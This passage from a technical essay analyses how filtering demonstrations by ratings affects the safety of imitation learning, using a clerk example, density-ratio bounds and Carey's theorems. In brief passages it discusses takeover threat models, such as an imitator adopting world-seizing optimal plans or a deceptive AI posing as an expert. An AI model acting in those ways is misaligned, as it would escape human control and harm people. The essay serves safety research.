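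The results with people are weaker. On recordings of six operators placing a square nut, ILEED succeeded 78.0 percent of the time, the same as cloning with memory. It did better than cloning on subsets of the operators, including the two experienced ones, where it scored 72.7 percent against 66.0. Each figure is an average of three training runs. Beliaev and colleagues also tested the method on endgames from about 10 million online chess games, dividing the players into five groups by rating. The estimated expertise rose with each higher-rated group, from 0.921 to 0.933, although the method never saw the ratings.

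However, real demonstrators often make the same mistakes. Suppose ten clerks can respond to a login problem in four ways. Six always skip the identity check and reset the password, while four always check identity first. ILEED's likelihood is highest when the shared policy always skips the check and the four careful clerks have an expertise of zero. A plain clone would skip the check 60 percent of the time, but the ILEED policy would always skip it. That is 0.74 bits of selection toward a dangerous habit without using any ratings. The ILEED policy would also always skip the check if only one clerk had been careful.

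Agreement may also depend indirectly on outcomes. If clerks see their own ratings and gradually adopt what pleases customers, the majority's habits are already partly selected by rating.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to avoid assuming that mistakes are random. Their method models each person as having a level of precision and a bias, which is a mistaken idea of what the task rewards. It then infers the true reward. But a person's actions depend only on the sum of the true reward and that person's bias, so a bias that everyone shares looks like part of the reward. The method also trains a policy on the inferred reward, so one can no longer argue that nobody chose the system's actions for their consequences.

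Hejna and colleagues measure predictability instead of agreement. Their method, DemInf, scores each demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information between situations and actions:

variety of actions overall − unpredictability of actions in a given situation

A high score means that the person does different things in different situations but is consistent within each one. According to Hejna and colleagues, training on the better-scoring demonstrations improved performance on a standard set of robot tasks by 5 to 10 percent. But a consistent demonstrator can still be dishonest, like a clerk who answers every refund complaint with the same false promise. The score may also be low for a clerk who improvises well in unusual cases.

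Handling hostile demonstrators requires methods that don't assume all demonstrators share a goal. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) allows a fixed fraction of the recorded actions to be arbitrarily bad. It uses a "median of means", which splits the data into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of those averages, so that a few corrupted batches have little influence. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) instead learns a weight for each demonstration and excludes those that appear adversarial. Neither method can distinguish a hostile demonstrator from an unusually good one by rarity alone.

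### Choosing people before their results are known

The company could also decide whom to record before any recording starts. Suppose 10 of its 50 clerks receive a bonus for high ratings, and they account for 15 of the 20 false promises. Excluding them for their conflict of interest leaves 5 false promises in 800 chats and lowers the rate from 2 to 0.6 percent. No other behavior becomes more than 1.25 times as common.

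Fixing the grounds for removal in advance keeps luck in the new recordings from affecting who is included. In the earlier example, the best fifth of clerks, chosen from 20 chats each, had a recorded advantage of 1.50 rating points, of which 1.31 were real. If the company chose the same clerks from last year's ratings and recorded new chats, the new chats would show an average advantage of 1.31.

But the clerks' habits would still have been selected by rating. A clerk who made a false promise in every chat last year would probably be among the ten chosen. The same applies to credentials that depend on earlier results, such as a promotion or a chess rating. The shuffling test therefore has to include every rating that influenced who qualified, not just those of the recorded chats.

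Excluding less skilled people can also remove useful data, as it did for cloning with memory in the test with six robot operators.

### Asking for help

The help-seeking imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* doesn't exclude any demonstrators. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its models of the demonstrator assigns. If the correct model is among them, the imitator is never more likely to take an action itself than the demonstrator is, so the density ratio for its own decisions is at most 1 in any situation.

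A setting called α controls how many models the imitator considers. A smaller α includes more models, so the imitator is safer but asks for help more often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever excluding the correct model is at most α divided by that model's initial weight. Their travel-agency simulation had 531,441 possible models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. With equal initial weights, that chance is at most about one in 190 million.

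The guarantee about how often the imitator asks is much weaker. The theorem limits the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking. For the simulation, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem therefore shows that requests eventually become rare but gives no useful estimate of when. In the simulation, the imitator asked in only about 1.5 percent of steps.

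This method protects against misunderstanding the demonstrators, but the imitator can still copy their bad behavior. If clerks make false promises in 2 percent of chats, an accurate model predicts false promises at that rate, and this doesn't trigger a query.

The company could instead build one model per clerk and take the minimum across clerks. One clerk who never makes false promises would be enough to rule them out. But the rule would also remove any useful action that even one clerk never takes, and the imitator would have to ask for help whenever the clerks' habits had nothing in common. Cohen and colleagues don't study this variation. In either version, whoever answers the requests for help becomes a demonstrator too, so the company would have to choose that person carefully.

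The help-seeking imitator is also a useful policy to keep a reinforcement learner close to. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the correct model is among those considered, a limit on KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the real demonstrator. This is because the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary imitators.

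The limit can be too strict, however. If the models disagree about everything, every action gets zero probability and the learner can't act without help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the imitator, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out a plausible model.

### When the company has to use outcomes

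Sometimes results are the only affordable evidence of quality. The company can then limit how far the selection goes.

One option is to mix in unfiltered data. If a share c of the training data comes from the top fraction q and the rest comes from all the chats, the largest density ratio is

(1 − c) + c/q

If half of the data comes from the top tenth, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 instead of 10. False promises would appear in 7 percent of the training data, halfway between the 2 percent in all the chats and the 12 percent in the best ones. The next table compares this mixture with simpler filters, assuming normally distributed scores and a clone that fits the data perfectly.

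| Training data | Largest density ratio | Smallest density ratio | Bits | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 0 | 3.32 | 1.76 |
| Half top 10%, half unfiltered | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Top 18% | 5.5 | 0 | 2.46 | 1.45 |
| Top 50% | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| All but the worst 10% | 1.11 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If the company mainly wants to keep rare harms rare, mixing in unfiltered chats is a poor choice, because keeping the top 18 percent puts the same limit on how much more common any behavior can become and raises the average score much more. Mixing is better at preserving rare skills, since no behavior falls below half of its original frequency. But it can't make up for a very strict filter. If half of the data were copies of the single best chat, that chat would still be about 500 times as likely as before. To hold the largest ratio to 2 with a top-tenth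 filter, the company could take only 11 percent of its data from the filtered chats, and it would be simpler to filter less strictly.

With weighted data, the company can cap the weights. In the earlier example, exponential weighting raised an action's probability from one in a million to 99.8 percent. If no weight could exceed ten times the usual one, the probability would rise only to about ten in a million.

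Capping the weights also lowers their average. Suppose 90 percent of chats have weight 1 and the rest have weight 100, so the average is 10.9. Capping the weights at five times that average, or 54.5, lowers the average to 6.35, so the largest density ratio is 54.5/6.35, or about 8.6. To bring the ratio down to 5, the company has to cap the weights at 9.

These limits are of little use unless the company records every keep rate, including those of filters that ignore ratings. If it keeps chats from the 80 percent of clerks who have completed training, drops the 2 percent that break a rule, and then keeps the better-rated half, the largest density ratio is 1/(0.8 × 0.98 × 0.5), or 2.55. That is 1.35 bits, and 1 bit of it comes from selecting on ratings.

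The record should also include rejected versions of the filter. If the company tries ten conduct rules and deploys the clone with the highest ratings, it has selected on outcomes. That selection can make a behavior up to ten times as likely as its average across the ten clones.

Developers can easily overlook earlier selection. Hejna and colleagues describe DemInf as unsupervised but assume that every demonstration succeeded. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption for Demo-SCORE and treat it as equivalent to discarding the failures. If half of the original attempts failed, discarding them applied 1 bit of selection on outcomes before either method began.

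## Is light filtering as safe as pure imitation?

Suppose the company drops only the 100 worst-rated of its 1,000 chats and clones the other 900. This applies 0.15 bits of selection and raises the average rating by about 0.4 points. There are good arguments that so mild a filter is almost harmless, but under one theorem it loses every guarantee that pure imitation has.

### At most 11 percent more hidden harm

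Each kept chat becomes 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as likely, so by the bound derived earlier the average hidden cost can rise by at most 11 percent.

The actual change depends on s, the share of all hidden cost that lies in the dropped tenth:

new cost / old cost = (1 − s) / 0.9

If the dropped 10 percent of chats contain 10 percent of the hidden harm, the average harm per chat stays the same. If they contain more, the filter reduces it. Suppose clerks lose their temper in 10 of 1,000 chats, which damages the company's reputation in ways the ratings don't measure, and 8 of those chats are among the 100 worst-rated, which the filter drops. That leaves 2 such chats in 900, so the rate falls from 1 percent to 0.22 percent.

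This view of filtering, in which risk grows gradually with selection, assumes that the clone reproduces the 900 chats exactly, that the clerks' hidden cost is acceptable in the first place, and that the filter is equally mild for every kind of complaint. Keeping it equally mild may require separate cutoffs, as with the easy and hard complaints earlier.

The bound also assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. If a chat can do up to c rating points of unmeasured good, Theorem 5 from Carey limits the hidden loss to 1.11k + 0.11c, where −k is the lowest that the clerks' average hidden effect can be. With k = 0.4, as before, dropping the worst tenth still gives a better guarantee than cloning everything, as long as c is below about 3 points.

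### Why only exact imitation keeps a guarantee

What if there is no limit on unmeasured good or on unmeasured harm? Under Carey's Theorem 9, pure imitation keeps its guarantee:

expected performance ≥ expected U − k

This follows from the definition of k, because a perfect imitator has the same average hidden effects as the demonstrators. Under Theorem 10, no other strategy has a guarantee. If a strategy differs even slightly from the demonstrations, some set of hidden effects consistent with the demonstrators' average makes it arbitrarily bad.

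The proof uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. A strategy that makes one action more likely must make another less likely. Put a large harm on the first action and a large benefit on the second, and choose their sizes so that they contribute −α and +α to the demonstrators' average. They cancel out for the demonstrators, but the strategy's average hidden effect is

−α · (density ratio of the harmful action − density ratio of the beneficial one)

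When the company drops the worst tenth, the first ratio can be 1.11 and the second can be 0. The average is then −1.11α, and α can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose one kept chat led to a disaster as bad as losing 100,000 rating points. Suppose also that in one dropped chat, a clerk annoyed a customer by insisting that they leave a house with a gas leak, and that this did 100,000 points of good. The two chats cancel out in the full records. A clone of the 900 kept chats would repeat the disaster once in every 900 conversations and never give the warning, for an average loss of 111 points per chat, compared with the 0.4 points gained by filtering.

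Theorem 10 applies equally to dropping one chat in a million and keeping only one in a million, but with a finite c, the amount of filtering matters. The part of the possible loss that comes from missing benefits is c · (1−q)/q. This is 0.11c for dropping the worst tenth and 9c for keeping only the top tenth, which is 81 times as much. The disagreement between the gradual view and the strict one is therefore largely about how much unmeasured good a low-scoring attempt can do.

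Carey also proves that when unmeasured harm is limited but unmeasured good is not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or full optimization, never from a filter in between. The table gives guaranteed performance in rating points. Its last column assumes the best-rated chat has a rating of 10 and a base probability of one in 1,000.

| Unmeasured effects of a chat | Clone everything | Drop the worst tenth | Always copy the best-rated chat |
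|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without limit, no good | 5.6 | 5.9 | −390 |
| Harm without limit, up to 1 point of good | 5.6 | 5.8 | −1,389 |
| Up to 20 points of harm, good without limit | 5.6 | −13.6 | −10 |
| No limit on either | 5.6 | none | none |

A developer who knows nothing about unmeasured effects has a clear reason to prefer the first column, but the light filter is slightly better for one who can rule out large unmeasured benefits.

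### Should the worst case guide practice?

In Theorem 10, an imaginary adversary assigns the hidden effects after seeing which chats the company drops. If large hidden effects are unrelated to ratings, the dropped chats have about the same average effect as the rest, and removing them changes little. The filter does serious damage only if chats with large benefits tend to get low ratings. This is possible because people often dislike hearing hard truths.

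The company can look for this pattern by reading the dropped chats. It can then replace the cap c in the guarantee with the average unmeasured good in those chats. With a light filter, one person can read all 100 of them, while a company that kept only the top tenth would have to read 900. Reading is less useful when the important effects appear much later or somewhere else. Very large hidden effects in both directions are harder to rule out for a system that acts independently for long periods, so the strict view deserves more weight there.

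A more basic problem with using Theorem 10 against light filtering is that the theorem gives no guarantee for an unfiltered clone either, because a real clone never matches its demonstrators exactly. For rare behaviors, chance alone typically causes larger errors than this filter does. If clerks make false promises in 2 percent of chats, a sample of 1,000 chats will contain 20 false promises, give or take about 4.4. That is an error of 22 percent, twice the largest increase the filter can cause. With 1,000 chats, the typical sampling error is larger than 11 percent for any behavior with a rate below about 7.5 percent.

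However, sampling error has no preferred direction, so some samples contain too many false promises and others too few. Averaged over all the samples the company might have collected, a clone that replayed random recordings would do everything exactly as often as the clerks. Theorem 9 would still hold for that average. A filter instead pushes every sample toward whatever customers rate well. An 11 percent error toward higher scores can therefore be worse than a random 22 percent error, especially if many companies use the same kind of filter.

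A neural network's errors can also have a direction, and they remain whether or not the company filters the data. So the strict argument is a reason to prefer unfiltered data, all else being equal, but it doesn't show that a plain clone has a guarantee that a lightly filtered one lacks.

### Does more capability always mean more danger?

Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (July 2022) that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it selects from to the extent that it is more powerful. A model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare among people. Selecting harder makes both more likely. The model might produce the work of a biologist on the best day of their life, or of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

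He adds that a prompt can have a similar effect. Asking a language model to answer as an extremely capable person improves the output, but it also raises the odds of a bad outcome, even before anyone ranks the samples.

Dropping the worst tenth hardly changes how often rare achievements or disasters occur. Something clerks do once in a billion chats becomes 1.11 times as likely, whether it is brilliant or terrible. The improvement comes from fewer failures, which can help a lot in long jobs. Suppose a job has 20 tasks in a row, clerks complete each task 90 percent of the time, and the filter removes exactly the failed attempts at each task. If success depends only on what the clone does, a plain clone finishes the job 12 percent of the time and a filtered clone always finishes it.

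The success rate has risen by a factor of 8.2, which is also the cap on the density ratio over the whole job (1/0.9²⁰). Jermyn's trade-off is therefore exact in this example, but only as an upper limit on the increase in risk, because a harmful course of action becomes 8.2 times as likely only if it never involves a failed task.

A commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone, when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. They were never meant to be safer than generative models. Light filtering does very well by that standard. If a trick that clerks use once in a million chats earned the best ratings, an optimizer would use it every time, and the filtered clone would use it 1.11 times in a million.

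The relevant comparison depends on what the company would otherwise deploy. If a plain clone is good enough, the filter adds a small risk for a small gain. If a plain clone fails too often to be useful and the company would otherwise use reinforcement learning on customer ratings, a light filter could make its system much safer.

The same commenter expects the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than flaws in the training distribution. The company's numbers support this. If one honest clerk left and the replacement made a false promise in all 20 of their chats, the rate of false promises would rise from 2 to 4 percent. Dropping the worst tenth would raise it to at most 2.22 percent.

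Another commenter warns that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden harm has no upper bound, and someone who replied doubts that useful bounds exist. The guarantee doesn't require an upper bound, because the 11 percent limit depends only on the average harm among the demonstrators. But the worry is justified in practice, because disasters too rare to appear in the company's records may account for most of that average.

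### No unfiltered starting point

The clerks aren't a random sample of people, because the company chose them from many applicants, dismissed those who upset customers and promoted those who didn't. Suppose it hired one applicant in 20 based on a practice conversation, then kept half of the new clerks after looking at their first ratings. A habit could then be up to 40 times as common among the remaining clerks as among the applicants, before anyone filters a chat. That is 5.32 bits of selection, and dropping the worst tenth of chats raises the maximum to 5.47 bits.

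Density ratios multiply, so earlier selection can increase the absolute effect of a light filter that adds another 0.15 bits. If false promises had a rate of 0.5 percent, the filter could add at most 0.06 percentage points. If hiring has already raised the rate to 2 percent, the same filter can add 0.22 points. Dismissing 0.15 bits as too small to matter would also justify each further mild filter, and 22 of them in a row are about as strict as keeping the top tenth.

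The opposite conclusion, that pure imitation was never special because somebody had always selected the data, is partly right. An unfiltered dataset isn't necessarily safe, since a company that cloned a reinforcement learner from all of its attempts would still copy an optimizer.

But the frequency argument for imitation only requires that the harms of the people imitated be known and tolerable, even if those people were selected. The company can judge its clerks by years of refunds, complaints and lawsuits, however they came to work there. It has no such record for the filtered clone, only a bound that relates the clone's behavior to the clerks'. Selection should therefore be counted from the latest distribution of behavior whose real consequences people have had time to observe. For a company that trains on the output of another developer's new model, this may mean counting from well before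 its own data begin.

### What happens to the two arguments for imitation

The frequency argument applies almost unchanged to light filtering. Cohen and Hutter base their case about extinction on something no human has ever done. Dropping low-rated chats can't add it to the data, so its probability stays at zero even if filtering multiplies the probability of the remaining chats by 1.11.

Cohen and colleagues' proof for their help-seeking imitator doesn't carry over as easily. The demonstrator answers the imitator's requests before anyone knows how the attempt will end, so a developer can't filter those answers by outcome the way they can filter old recordings. Unless the developer changes the algorithm, the imitator's models would have to fit two slightly different kinds of behavior.

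Cohen and Hutter also discuss an objection from David Krueger that bears directly on filtering. "Achieve this goal optimally" might be a simpler description of an imitator's data than "achieve this goal as a person would", and the imitator might then act on the simpler description. They answer that the imitator has to explain all of its data, and that even very careful human work looks nothing like planning that would seize the world's resources to ensure success. A dataset of only optimally planned actions would undermine the first part of this answer, but they doubt that anyone could build one, because people generally can't recognize optimal plans.

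An outcome filter only ranks results, so it doesn't need to recognize a plan. But after the company removes the worst tenth of its 1,000 chats, the remaining 900 are still full of ordinary human mistakes, and Cohen and Hutter's answer applies to them as well as it did to the full set. Their answer is weaker if the developer keeps only one attempt in a million, or if the attempts come from a model that can plan better than people.

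The other argument for imitation was that nobody picked the system's actions for their measured consequences. This is no longer strictly true once ratings are used to choose the chats the clone learns from, but the filter's effect can be bounded. If a filter makes a behavior r times as common, a share of 1 − 1/r of the behavior's frequency after filtering is due to the filter. Since r is at most 1/q, this share is at most 1 − q.

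If the company drops the worst tenth of chats, the ratings account for at most 10 percent of the clone's false promises. If it keeps only the top tenth, the limit is 90 percent. In the earlier example, where the rate rose from 2 to 12 percent, the share is 83 percent. Measured this way, a filter weakens the argument in proportion to how hard it selects, so dropping a few chats doesn't invalidate it.

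This calculation assumes the clone copies frequencies. A network might instead learn new ways of pleasing customers. The 900 chats create little training pressure to do so, because copying the clerks already predicts those chats well, but the keep fraction doesn't rule it out.

### Where a light filter belongs

Much of the recent debate compares imitation with reinforcement learning without classifying filtered imitation. Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) conclude that regulators can safely treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term, which they describe as "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". A filtered clone is trained to imitate people's more successful attempts. A regulator who looked only at the training method would count a clone of the best one in a million attempts as an imitator.

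*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* instead draws the line at dramatic increases in capabilities. It argues for building capable systems through pure language modeling, and accepts further training for helpfulness or alignment if it stays below that line. That test could exclude even mild filters. In the GLM-4.6 experiment described earlier, the model fine-tuned on filtered attempts scored about twice as high as the one fine-tuned on unfiltered attempts. A limit on the total density ratio, measured relative to behavior with a known record, would fit the safety arguments better than either line.

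By that measure, dropping the worst tenth is slightly less safe than perfect imitation, which nobody can build, and probably about as safe as the plain clone the company could train. This comparison holds if the company filters whole attempts by people, filters only once, keeps the filter mild for every kind of complaint and reads the chats it drops. The clerks' honesty then matters far more than the filter. The comparison doesn't hold if the company drops the worst tenth of replies at every step of a long task, or keeps filtering the clone's own output, because the limit of 1.11 then applies only to a single step or round.
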